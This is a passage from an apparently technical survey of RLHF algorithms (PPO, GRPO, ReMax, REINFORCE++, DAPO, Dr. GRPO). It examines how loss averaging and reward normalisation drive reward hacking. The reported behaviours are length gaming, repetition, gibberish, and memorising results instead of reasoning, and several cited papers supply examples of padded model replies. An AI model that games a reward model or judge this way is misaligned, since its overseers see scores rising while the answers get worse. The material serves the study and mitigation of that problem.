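| Clip | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

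Under plain PPO, answers more than doubled in length, even though the training code penalized answers above a maximum length. The win rate without length correction was 0.37%, or about three wins in 805 comparisons. Padding alone would not lower the win rate that much. In one of the paper's samples, a user asks for slides on chip design in aerospace, and the model replies with incoherent phrases about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and cosmic threads. Fu and colleagues also saw plain PPO produce excessively verbose answers and answers that stayed on topic but ignored the request. Asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, a model from the second part of the study described beaches, spas and snorkelling at length and gave no comparison.

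The LSC row looks more like length gaming as defined here. After training, answers were 73% longer and had a win rate of 53.8%. With the length correction, the win rate fell to 47.6%, so the extra text brought no measurable gain. PAR also lengthened answers, by about a third, but its length-controlled win rate rose by 21 points, so this judge found a real improvement alongside the length inflation.

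Like GRPO, mean-std subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes both from earlier answers to all prompts instead of from a group of answers to one prompt. It did not prevent answers from growing longer or losing quality. This may be because the running mean rises with the policy's scores, so the policy needs ever higher scores to stay above it. Clip has the same weakness, because its ceiling rises with the mean. PAR's reference answers come from the starting model and do not change. Min-max also uses running statistics, however, and its win rate did not decline until the second pass through the data.

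Two further PPO experiments also suggest that plain PPO over-optimized the score. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Capping the score had the same two effects.

### PPO, A2C and GRPO on four base models

In the second part, Fu and colleagues changed the algorithm. They used about 43,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and measured win rates against the starting model on up to 256 test prompts. GPT-5-nano was the judge. The table describes the runs with unshaped scores. "Hacking" means the proxy reward rose while the win rate stalled or fell, and "collapse" means both dropped sharply.

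| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacking after about 10,000 prompts | Hacking, then collapse; win rate ends at 40% | Stable, with mild hacking late in the run |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse; win rate falls to zero | Hacking, then collapse; win rate falls from about 50% to zero | Mild hacking late in the run |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hacking, then collapse | Stable | Sustained hacking; win rate falls from about 68% to 52% |
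| Qwen3-4B-Base | Gradual improvement | Stable, little improvement | Improvement to a win rate of about 84% |

GRPO never collapsed, and on both Gemma models the gap between reward and win rate was small. On Llama, the proxy reward kept rising for well over half of the run while the win rate fell 16 points. With 256 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no sustained hacking under any algorithm, and Fu and colleagues speculate that earlier reasoning training made it less sensitive.

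The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the learning rate and training duration separately for each combination. The learning rate sets how far each update can move the policy. The table gives the learning rate in millionths, followed by the share of training prompts the run covered.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.6, 50% | 0.3, 50% | 2.0, 20% |
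| Gemma2-9B | 0.3, 10% | 0.15, 10% | 0.3, 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2, 10% | 0.1, 10% | 2.0, 10% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.2, 10% | 0.1, 10% | 4.0, 10% |

On Gemma2-2B, the GRPO run stopped after about 8,600 prompts, before the point at which reward hacking began with PPO (about 10,000 prompts) or A2C (about 15,000). But GRPO did not necessarily train less than PPO, because its learning rate was more than three times as high and it sampled five answers per prompt. These differences make the GRPO and PPO runs hard to compare.

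In the Llama runs, GRPO's learning rate was ten times PPO's and twenty times A2C's. This difference might explain both the sustained reward hacking under GRPO and the stability of A2C. The A2C model might also have started hacking the reward if it had moved as far from the starting model as the GRPO model did.

PPO and GRPO used the same learning rate and number of prompts only on Gemma2-9B. In that setting, PPO's win rate fell to zero, while GRPO showed only mild hacking. A2C also collapsed, at half the learning rate. The comparison between PPO and GRPO is the paper's best evidence that GRPO is less prone to severe failure. However, each algorithm was run only once, and GRPO trained on five times as many answers and applied its KL penalty in the loss instead of in the reward.

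These runs don't show whether GRPO reduces length gaming or repetition, because the second part of the study tracks only proxy reward and win rate. The mild hacking on the Gemma models may have been padding or something else. The paper's human evaluation doesn't answer the question either, because it included no answers from GRPO or plain PPO. Two of the researchers rated 200 pairs from the run with PPO and PAR on Gemma2-2B, and their overall win rates of 70.0% and 71.5% were close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

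### Could an unstable critic be to blame?

Fu and colleagues suspect that the critic causes part of the trouble. A reward model's scores have no upper limit, and large scores make the returns $G_t$ vary more. The critic learns to predict these returns by minimising the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{critic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(s_t)-G_t)^2\big]$$

which becomes harder as the returns spread out. The critic's errors then enter the advantages, and the policy takes large steps in poor directions. If this is right, bounding the reward should help algorithms with a critic most. The critic's loss was in fact steadier under PAR than under plain PPO.

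The paper adds a theorem. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The experiments use $\gamma = 0.999$, which makes the limit one million, too high to explain anything. But if we ignore the KL penalty, PAR gives only one reward, between 0 and 1, at the end of the answer, so the variance of the return cannot exceed 1/4.

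The hypothesis is more convincing for collapse than for hacking. When A2C collapsed on Gemma2-2B, the proxy reward fell from about 5.5 to 1.7. Reward hacking would have raised it, so a failure of the training process is a more likely cause. Collapses occurred in four of the eight runs with a critic and in none of the four GRPO runs, which had no critic. Hacking occurred both with and without a critic. With GRPO on Llama, for example, the proxy reward rose while the answers got worse. Length gaming also raises the proxy reward, so repairing the critic would not remove the incentive for it.

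Fu and colleagues also count it as support that PAR helped less under GRPO. On Llama, PAR raised the final win rate from about 52% to 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, plain GRPO finished slightly ahead, at about 84% compared with 81%. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation could produce the same pattern. Suppose four answers lead the reference by 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 points:

| Lead | PAR reward | GRPO advantage from PAR | GRPO advantage from plain scores |
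|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.9820 | −1.38 | −1.34 |
| 4.1 | 0.9837 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| 4.2 | 0.9852 | +0.49 | +0.45 |
| 4.3 | 0.9866 | +1.30 | +1.34 |

The sigmoid shrinks the differences between the rewards to less than 2% of their original size, but GRPO restores them when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A saturated reward therefore changes the policy almost as much as an unsaturated one. PPO in this study also rescaled its advantages, but over a whole batch and after subtracting the KL penalty, so answers on the flat part of the sigmoid still affected the policy less than others.

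Li, Lou and colleagues' results with Qwen3 chat models trained with GRPO support this explanation, because answer length doubled even though the reward was already a sigmoid of the lead over a reference answer. Fu and colleagues did not test PAR with RLOO, which has neither a critic nor a division by the standard deviation. That test would help to separate the two explanations, because if PAR still helped a great deal, the critic could not be the main reason for its benefit.

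### PPO and ReMax at equal length

Chen and colleagues, who developed ODIN, trained the same model with PPO and with ReMax, an algorithm that replaces the critic with a second answer. ReMax generates this answer greedily, always taking the most probable next token, and uses its reward as the baseline:

$$A^{\mathrm{ReMax}} = \hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,\bar y)$$

Here $\bar y$ is the greedy answer and $\hat r$ is the score after the KL penalty. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists the features of RLHF that make such a simple method workable: generating text is fast, each token fully determines the next state, and the reward is for the whole answer. ReMax uses the greedy answer's reward only as a baseline and doesn't train on the answer itself. As with RLOO's baseline, subtracting this reward doesn't change the average update or any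 length bias in it.

The starting model was Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 220 tokens. The reward model learned from about 22,000 preference pairs in OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's, and the researchers summarised its verdicts as a win score:

$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100\times\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

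With 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties, the win score is 70. GPT-4 may itself favour long answers, so Chen and colleagues ran each algorithm with many settings, plotted win score against length, and compared the best scores at each length. This is fairer than comparing single runs because it separates gains in quality from increases in length.

The answer lengths in this comparison depend on the chosen settings as well as the algorithm, so it doesn't show which algorithm games length less, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does. They limited PPO's answers to 512 tokens and ReMax's to 1,024, and searched different ranges of learning rates and KL coefficients for the two algorithms. Their initial ReMax runs mostly ended above 225 tokens, so they added runs with other KL coefficients to cover more lengths.

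In the PPO experiments, a larger KL penalty kept answers short but lowered the win score. With reward clipping disabled, tighter limits on each policy update raised the win score at a given length by about 2.5 points. Training on answers from an older version of the policy made long answers more likely, contrary to what the researchers expected. Differences in such settings can therefore change answer length even when the algorithm is the same.

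Changing the reward model helped both algorithms. ODIN gives it two outputs, a quality score $q$ and a length score $\ell$, and trains their sum on preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It adds this term:

$$\big|\rho(q,\text{length})\big| - \rho(\ell,\text{length})$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising it pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. A further term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. Reinforcement learning then uses only $q$. At lengths of 210 tokens and above, ODIN achieved higher win scores than the standard reward model with both PPO and ReMax, even though the standard runs also included reward clipping and length penalties. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length preferred the ODIN versions too.

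The paper includes one reply from a model trained using PPO with the standard reward model and a length penalty. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the model uses 69 tokens to give the correct sum, repeat that it is 8 and not 9, say it is glad to have helped, and invite more questions. The ODIN version corrects the sum in 18 tokens. The researchers picked this example, so it is weak evidence of how common such repetition was.

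ODIN's later failure in the experiment by Fu and colleagues is striking. It produced the longest answers of any method they tested, with a win rate of zero. The model, data and training settings were different, and the policy may have found faults in the quality score that have nothing to do with length. But ODIN may also have left some length bias in place:

| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy when the longer answer was better | Accuracy when the shorter answer was better |
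|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation between ODIN's quality score and length almost disappears, yet ODIN is still far more accurate on pairs where annotators chose the longer answer than on pairs where they chose the shorter one. Training computes the correlation over a batch that mixes prompts, whereas each accuracy figure comes from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Among answers to one prompt, the quality score evidently still tends to be higher for longer answers. Part of this tendency may be legitimate, if longer answers were often better in ways the model can detect. The length correction that Fein and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, which matters most for training that compares a group of answers to the same prompt.

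### Normalising over the batch instead of the group

Hu, Liu and Shen (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, argue that sampling several answers per prompt increases the risk of reward hacking. In their view, RLOO and GRPO push the policy towards the highest-scoring answer to each training prompt, which leads to overfitting on simple prompts. Their algorithm, REINFORCE++, can train on a single answer per prompt and normalises over all the answers in a batch, whatever their prompts:

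$$A_t = r(x,y) - \beta\sum_{i\ge t}\mathrm{KL}_i, \qquad A_t^{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{A_t-\mathrm{mean}_{\mathrm{batch}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathrm{batch}}}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the KL penalty at token $i$. A batch might contain 1,024 answers. A variant keeps the group mean as baseline but still divides by the standard deviation of the batch.

This should reduce the effect of a weak length bias. In the earlier example, four equally good answers have length bonuses from 0.05 to 0.20, and GRPO gives them advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. If the scores in the whole batch have a standard deviation of 1, the variant gives them advantages from about −0.08 to +0.08. The bias still pushes the policy towards longer answers, but in proportion to its size.

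Hu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 700,000 preference pairs and used 20,000 prompts to compare five algorithms. The table gives each algorithm's Arena-Hard score and average answer length in tokens. The Arena-Hard judge may favour long answers.

| Algorithm | Baseline | Divides by | Score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | 46.7 | 832 |
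| REINFORCE++ variant | Group mean | Batch standard deviation | 44.2 | 834 |
| GRPO | Group mean | Group standard deviation | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other answers | Nothing | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | Greedy answer | Nothing | 45.1 | 805 |

GRPO's answers were 28 tokens (about 3%) longer than REINFORCE++'s, and their scores were practically the same. Hu and colleagues divide score by length and conclude that REINFORCE++ is more efficient. This ratio is questionable because a model that wrote half as much and scored half as well would look equally efficient. The paper gives no margin of error and no answer length from before training, so we can't tell from its table how much any of the algorithms lengthened answers.

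The comparison also offers little support for the idea that dividing by a group's standard deviation makes answers long, since RLOO doesn't do this and its answers were the longest. The division can still matter when answers are almost equally good, as the arithmetic shows, but here its effect on average length was small or hidden by other differences.

Hu and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence of reward hacking in general. GRPO earned a higher proxy reward than REINFORCE++ throughout training and moved away from the starting model much faster, yet did no better on Arena-Hard. It also averaged lower on four mathematics and coding tests (83.5 compared with 85.5), although one coding test accounts for about two thirds of that gap. The extra reward evidently did not reflect better answers. Padding probably explains little of the extra reward, since GRPO's answers were only slightly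 longer.

When rewarded for correct answers, models trained with GRPO wrote shorter answers than those trained with REINFORCE++, averaging about 600 tokens on logic puzzles compared with about 1,000. The relative difference was larger when Hu and colleagues trained on only 30 competition problems. Answers from the GRPO model shrank to an average of 30 tokens, while those from the REINFORCE++ model averaged 425. The GRPO model then solved 95% of the training problems and none of the new ones on a first attempt, so it had apparently memorised the results and dropped the reasoning.

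## How GRPO's loss weights long and short answers

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a training run needs a rule, called the loss aggregation, for how much a 1,000-token answer counts compared with a 100-token one. This rule can affect answer length even if the reward ignores length. GRPO's original loss penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Two popular variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, remove this difference, but DAPO's rule can lengthen answers in another way if the long ones tend to score well.

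### Three ways to average the loss

Let $g_{i,t}$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ in answer $i$. For a group of $K$ answers with lengths $\ell_i$, the updates on the first gradient step after sampling are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Original GRPO:}\quad & \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{1}{\ell_i}\sum_t A_i\,g_{i,t}\\ \text{DAPO:}\quad & \frac{1}{\sum_j \ell_j}\sum_i\sum_t A_i\,g_{i,t}\\ \text{Dr. GRPO:}\quad & \frac{1}{K L}\sum_i\sum_t A_i\,g_{i,t}\end{aligned}$$

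Original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so every answer has the same total weight. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed averaging over all tokens in the group instead, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used the same average at about the same time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which divides each answer's summed token loss by a constant $L$, such as the maximum answer length, instead of by the answer's own length. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes its update the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

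In this example, a group has two right answers, one 100 tokens long and one 1,000, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the GRPO advantages are +1 and −1. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the probability of the right answers up and that of the wrong ones down. It omits the common factor of 1/4, sets $L$ to 2,000, and keeps the advantages at ±1 throughout to isolate the effect of the averaging.

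| Loss | Per token, 100-token answer | Per token, 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| DAPO | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Under original GRPO, if one answer is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens gets a tenth of the penalty when the answer is wrong and a tenth of the reinforcement when it is right. DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight all tokens in a group equally, which gives the long answer ten times the total influence of the short one. *HISPO* (2026) describes this as a drawback of DAPO's correction, since longer-than-average answers contribute more to the gradient and shorter ones less.

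Within a single group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ only in the overall size of the update. Across prompts, they can also differ in how much weight they give each token. If the answers to one prompt average 200 tokens and the answers to another average 2,000, DAPO's formula gives each token in the first group ten times the weight of a token in the second. Dr. GRPO gives them the same weight.

### Shorter right answers and longer wrong ones

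Liu and colleagues describe two biases in the original loss. It reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are short and penalizes wrong answers less when they are long. As a result, the policy learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

In the example, these effects cancel out in the average length. They need not do so. Suppose that an update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta A_i/\ell_i}$ under original GRPO and by $e^{\eta A_i/L}$ under Dr. GRPO, with $\eta$ small. Because the advantages sum to zero, the average length then changes by about

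$$-\eta\,\bar\ell\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_i\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}\quad\text{(original GRPO)},\qquad \frac{\eta}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_i A_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{(Dr. GRPO)}$$

Now suppose both right answers are 400 tokens long and the wrong ones are still 100 and 1,000. The right answers are shorter on average, so we would expect training to shorten the policy's answers. Dr. GRPO does shorten them, since the average of $A_i\ell_i$ is −75. Under original GRPO, the average of $A_i/\ell_i$ is −0.0015, and average length rises. The short wrong answer gets by far the largest penalty per token, so the probability of short answers falls faster than that of long ones. The scores are the same under both losses and do not depend on length, so the growth comes from the original GRPO loss.

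Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives a general formula for this distortion. If $S$ is the gradient of a whole answer's log-probability and the baseline is the expected reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{\ell}\,(r-\mathbb{E}[r])\,S\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{\ell}\Big]\nabla\mathbb{E}[r] + \nabla\,\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\ell},\,r\Big)$$

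The first term raises the expected reward, as intended. The second raises the covariance between brevity and reward, which pushes high-scoring answers to be shorter and low-scoring ones to be longer. Schwab derives the formula for batches with one answer per prompt, but it also applies to a GRPO group if the division by the standard deviation is left out, because the group is a batch in which every answer has the same prompt. The formula holds for both graded scores and right-or-wrong rewards.

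Dividing by length also stops baselines from dropping out of the average update, as they normally do whatever their value. Schwab shows that with the factor $1/\ell$, a baseline $b$ leaves behind the term $-b\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[1/\ell]$. If a critic's prediction for a prompt is too high by a fixed amount, the update therefore lowers the expected value of $1/\ell$, which pushes the policy towards longer answers. The group mean avoids this drift because it is correct on average. Comparing several answers can help with length in this narrow sense, by removing a problem that the loss itself created.

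The direction of the effect depends on which answers score well. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, short lists were more likely to have a positive advantage. The paper argues that the original loss then pushed the model towards listing too few objects, so it switched to Dr. GRPO's constant.

### What Dr. GRPO did to wrong answers

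Liu and colleagues compared the two losses by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions, with one point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise. Answers became longer under both losses as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers from the Dr. GRPO model were substantially shorter than those from the GRPO model. The paper plots these lengths but doesn't give the numbers. GRPO also lengthened answers more than Dr. GRPO did in a run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

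These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of loss aggregation. Dr. GRPO also removed the division by the standard deviation, and that division alone can have a large effect on length.

The paper does give figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model whose growing answers had prompted the investigation. They compare it with its base model on 500 MATH questions, leaving out truncated answers, and count characters:

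| | Base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Right and wrong answers grew by the same factor. If the loss had mainly lengthened wrong answers and shortened right ones, wrong answers should have grown much more. The comparison is imperfect, because the questions the trained model still gets wrong are probably harder than the ones the base model got wrong, and Liu and colleagues suspect that harder questions lead to longer answers anyway. But that would also make wrong answers grow more. The loss can therefore explain only part of the growth in this model's answers, and perhaps a small part.

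PPO code can have the same length bias. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and report that all five divide the loss by the answer's length even though PPO's formula doesn't. A comparison between PPO and GRPO can therefore hide the bias's effect if both programs have it, or lead researchers to attribute the effect to the wrong cause if only one does.

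### Gibberish and loops in long samples

DAPO changed the average for a related reason. It reports that when Qwen2.5-32B was trained on competition mathematics, very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words. It argues that averaging within answers fails to penalise these patterns properly.

For example, a wrong answer of 100 tokens might have 90 of them in a loop, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens might have 900 in a loop. Original GRPO gives both loops the same total penalty, 0.9 in the table's units, while DAPO penalizes the longer loop ten times as much. The original loss also reduces what the model could learn from a long right answer, because each step of good reasoning gets less credit than it would in a short one.

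*DAPO* reports that averaging the loss within each answer led to an "unhealthy" increase in length and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Both rose more slowly when the loss was averaged over all tokens. The paper associates excessively high entropy with gibberish and repetition but doesn't count either, so the experiment can't show how much repetition the change removed.

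The researchers added their changes one at a time, and the new average raised the score on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%. Plain GRPO had reached 30%, and the finished system reached 50%. However, the run already included a penalty on answers longer than 16,384 tokens when they changed the average, and that penalty may have removed some of the worst samples. They kept the new average mainly because training became more stable.

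### Does averaging over all tokens cause verbosity?

If averaging the loss over all tokens, as *DAPO* recommends, also made answers verbose, but for a different reason, averaging within each answer might be safer.

Papers can disagree about which average a training program uses by default. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes averaging over all tokens as the default in verl, but Liu and colleagues had listed verl among the programs that divide by answer length. The default may have changed, or the two papers may describe the code differently. A claim that "the default" lengthens answers is therefore unclear unless the writer says which average they mean.

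Averaging the loss over all tokens gives a long answer more total influence, whether the answer is right or wrong. This pushes the policy towards longer answers if long answers tend to be right, and towards shorter ones if they tend to be wrong. Verbosity is therefore plausible where a correct solution takes more text than a failed attempt, and *DAPO*'s advice is plausible where the longest samples are failures.

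Huang and colleagues call this dependence sign-length coupling. For a group with $k$ right answers, they write DAPO's objective as

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{token}} \;\propto\; \frac{\sqrt{k(K-k)}}{\sum_j\ell_j}\,\big(\bar\ell_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar\ell_-\,\bar\delta_-\big)$$

where $\bar\ell_+$ and $\bar\ell_-$ are the average lengths of the right and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average contributions of their tokens before the advantage is applied. If wrong answers average 1,000 tokens and right ones 400, the wrong side has 2.5 times the weight per answer. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) had made the same point about DAPO and called the result a systematic negative bias.

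Their remedy, balanced aggregation, averages over all the tokens of the right answers, does the same for the wrong answers, and then weights the two averages by the number of answers on each side:

$$\frac{k}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\sum_t A_i\,g_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{K-k}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\sum_t A_i\,g_{i,t}$$

Here $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the total numbers of tokens in the right and wrong answers. In the group with two right answers of 400 tokens each and wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each token in a right answer gets a weight of +0.0025 and each token in a wrong answer gets −0.0018, again without the factor of 1/4. The right and wrong answers then have equal total weight, and tokens in the long wrong answer are no longer penalized less than tokens in the short one.

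Huang and colleagues tested the three averages on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, using 16 answers per problem and 500 training steps. The table gives average accuracy in per cent across six mathematics and coding benchmarks, first at the best point in training and then at the end.

| Model and training data | Within answers | All tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, 34.5 | 36.0, 33.6 | 36.3, 34.2 |
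| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, 31.7 | 35.4, 32.9 | 34.2, 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, 44.8 | 48.8, 43.6 | 49.3, 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, 46.1 | 48.4, 43.5 | 48.8, 46.4 |

They conclude that averaging the loss over all tokens works better when answer lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers have similar average lengths. Averaging within each answer works better when lengths vary less and the gap between those averages is larger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had more variable lengths and a smaller gap than Qwen3-1.7B.

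The criterion makes sense, but two models are too few to support it well, and the results only partly match it. On DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had higher final accuracy with the average that should have suited it less. On Polaris, the best accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B also contradicted the prediction. Balanced aggregation finished first in three of the four settings, but two of those leads were only 0.3 points.

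The paper's most useful evidence on verbosity is its plot of the training loss. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss under all-token averaging stayed well above zero because wrong answers were longer than right ones. On the first step after sampling, that loss equals $-\sum_i A_i\ell_i$ divided by the total number of tokens. A positive loss means that $\sum_i A_i\ell_i$ is negative, which makes answers shorter by the calculation above. All-token averaging therefore probably discouraged length in these runs.

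Huang and colleagues also use the word "bias" differently from Liu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues mean an imbalance between right and wrong answers, whereas Liu and colleagues mean a departure from the gradient of the expected reward. Dr. GRPO is unbiased in Liu and colleagues' sense but also has the imbalance. Schwab's analysis suggests that when rewards are only right or wrong, the imbalance matters less than it seems to. If all right answers to a prompt get one fixed weight and all wrong answers get another, the choice of weights changes the size of the expected update but not its direction. Any benefit of balanced aggregation would then have to come from something else, such as less noise or a different balance between prompts.

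### What no length weight can achieve

Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the expected reward but gives long answers more total weight, while the original GRPO gives all answers the same total weight but follows a different gradient. Schwab cites a 2026 study by Ding and colleagues on when a method can follow the correct gradient and also be neutral towards length. Their results cover different classes of policy and rest on explicit assumptions about what the policy can represent, called realizability assumptions.

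A simple case shows why the two aims conflict. Assume that the policy can change the probability of every answer independently, that the baseline is exact, and that the loss multiplies each token's contribution by a weight $w(\ell)$ that depends only on the answer's length. Take two answers that earn the same above-average reward, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. To increase the expected reward most efficiently, an update should raise both log-probabilities equally, so

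$$w(100) = w(1000)$$

Giving both answers the same total weight requires

$$100\,w(100) = 1000\,w(1000)$$

No positive weight satisfies both equations. The same argument applies to any two different lengths, so a correct gradient requires a constant weight, as in Dr. GRPO, while giving every answer the same total weight requires $w(\ell)\propto 1/\ell$, as in original GRPO. An intermediate weight such as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ achieves neither.

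A wrong gradient isn't necessarily a harmful one, however. Under the same assumption of independent probabilities, Schwab proves that dividing by length never lowers the success rate to first order if every answer is definitely right or wrong. Language models don't meet this assumption, because their parameters are shared between answers, and without it the update can do harm. Schwab constructs a policy with three possible answers:

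| Answer | Length | Probability | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 10% | −0.0019 |
| Right, short | 1 | 10% | +0.0090 |
| Right, long | 100 | 80% | −0.0071 |

The logits are the numbers that the softmax function turns into probabilities, and the last column shows the direction of the expected update. The short right answer becomes more likely, but the long right answer becomes so much less likely that the success rate falls. This happens only because the right answers differ so much in length. If the long one were less than about 33 times as long as the short one, the success rate in this example would rise.

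In a separate simulation, dividing by length reduced the success rate at first, but the rate later recovered and overtook that of the version without the division. The direction of the initial updates therefore doesn't determine which loss works better over a whole run.

The conflict also depends on the type of loss. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a squared-error loss that reaches zero when the policy matches its target on every answer. If the model can represent that policy, any positive length weight leaves the best policy unchanged. If it can't, the weight determines which answers the model fits less accurately. When the loss is divided by length, an error on a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as an equal error on a 1,000-token answer.

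### With a learned reward model

*DAPO*, Liu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all used rewards that check the answer against a known solution. The same arithmetic applies to learned reward models, because it involves only advantages and lengths. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also attributes these effects to how GRPO normalises and averages, not to checkable rewards.

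The practical advice doesn't carry over as easily to RLHF with a learned reward model. In mathematics, wrong answers tend to be longer, so long answers tend to have negative advantages. A reward model with a length bias reverses this pattern. If it gives a padded or repetitive answer a high score, DAPO reinforces every token without GRPO's reduction for length, so the correction that suppressed loops in failed solutions would make them more common.

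Returning to original GRPO would not solve the problem. The earlier example had four equally good answers of 100 to 400 tokens, a small length bonus and advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. Under the same small-update assumption and with the same $\eta$, average length grows by $0.68\eta$ with original GRPO and by $0.45\eta$ with DAPO. Compared with DAPO, the original loss reinforces the longest answer less per token, but it penalises the shortest answer, which has the lowest score, much more. The ratio depends on the lengths and on how the optimiser scales its steps, but both losses make answers longer.

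The KL penalty, which *DAPO* and Liu and colleagues left out, doesn't correct this either. In the original loss it is inside the same average as the reward term, so a long answer shrinks both by the same factor.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how strongly a continuous score can affect answer length. It trained a policy on a critic's score, which tended to be lower for longer answers. Among answers to the same problem that were equally right or wrong, the correlation between score and length was −0.43. The paper also tested corrections that removed increasing amounts of this dependence. During training, answers became 35% shorter with no correction, 4% shorter and 13% longer with two intermediate corrections, and 34% longer with the strongest. Longer answers were also wrong more often, so part of the dependence was legitimate and a full correction may have removed useful information.

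Dr. GRPO's constant is the easiest choice to justify when the reward model is learned, because it adds no length preference of its own. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that the constant makes gradients noisier. The constant also does not remove the reward model's own preference for length.

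## Judges that compare answers with each other

A judge that reads two answers side by side might be less likely to prefer a padded one, because padding is easier to notice next to a concise answer. A group baseline or a different loss average doesn't change which answers a reward model prefers. The evidence that side-by-side comparison helps is mixed. In a mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind, a policy learned to exploit its judge faster when the judge compared solutions than when it assessed them one at a time. In two experiments on creative writing, training with comparisons led to less repetition or shorter answers than training without them, but both experiments also changed other things.

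### What a direct comparison adds

In the soft-boiled egg example, a judge that sees only the padded answer may mistake the extra text for thoroughness. If it also sees "about six minutes", it can tell that the praise and the summary added nothing. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models for creative writing, uses a pairwise judge partly for this reason and claims that comparison reduces the verbosity bias of models that score answers alone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) includes a written penalty for stories of well over 2,000 words that dilute the plot but score higher than more focused stories in the same group. The padding evidently stood out beside the other stories.

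A judge can also just prefer the longer of two answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* includes a derivation that shows when this matters. Suppose an update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta w}$, where $w$ is the answer's chance of beating another answer from the same policy. For small $\eta$, average quality $q$ then changes by about

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|q-q'|\,\big(P_{\text{better}}-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

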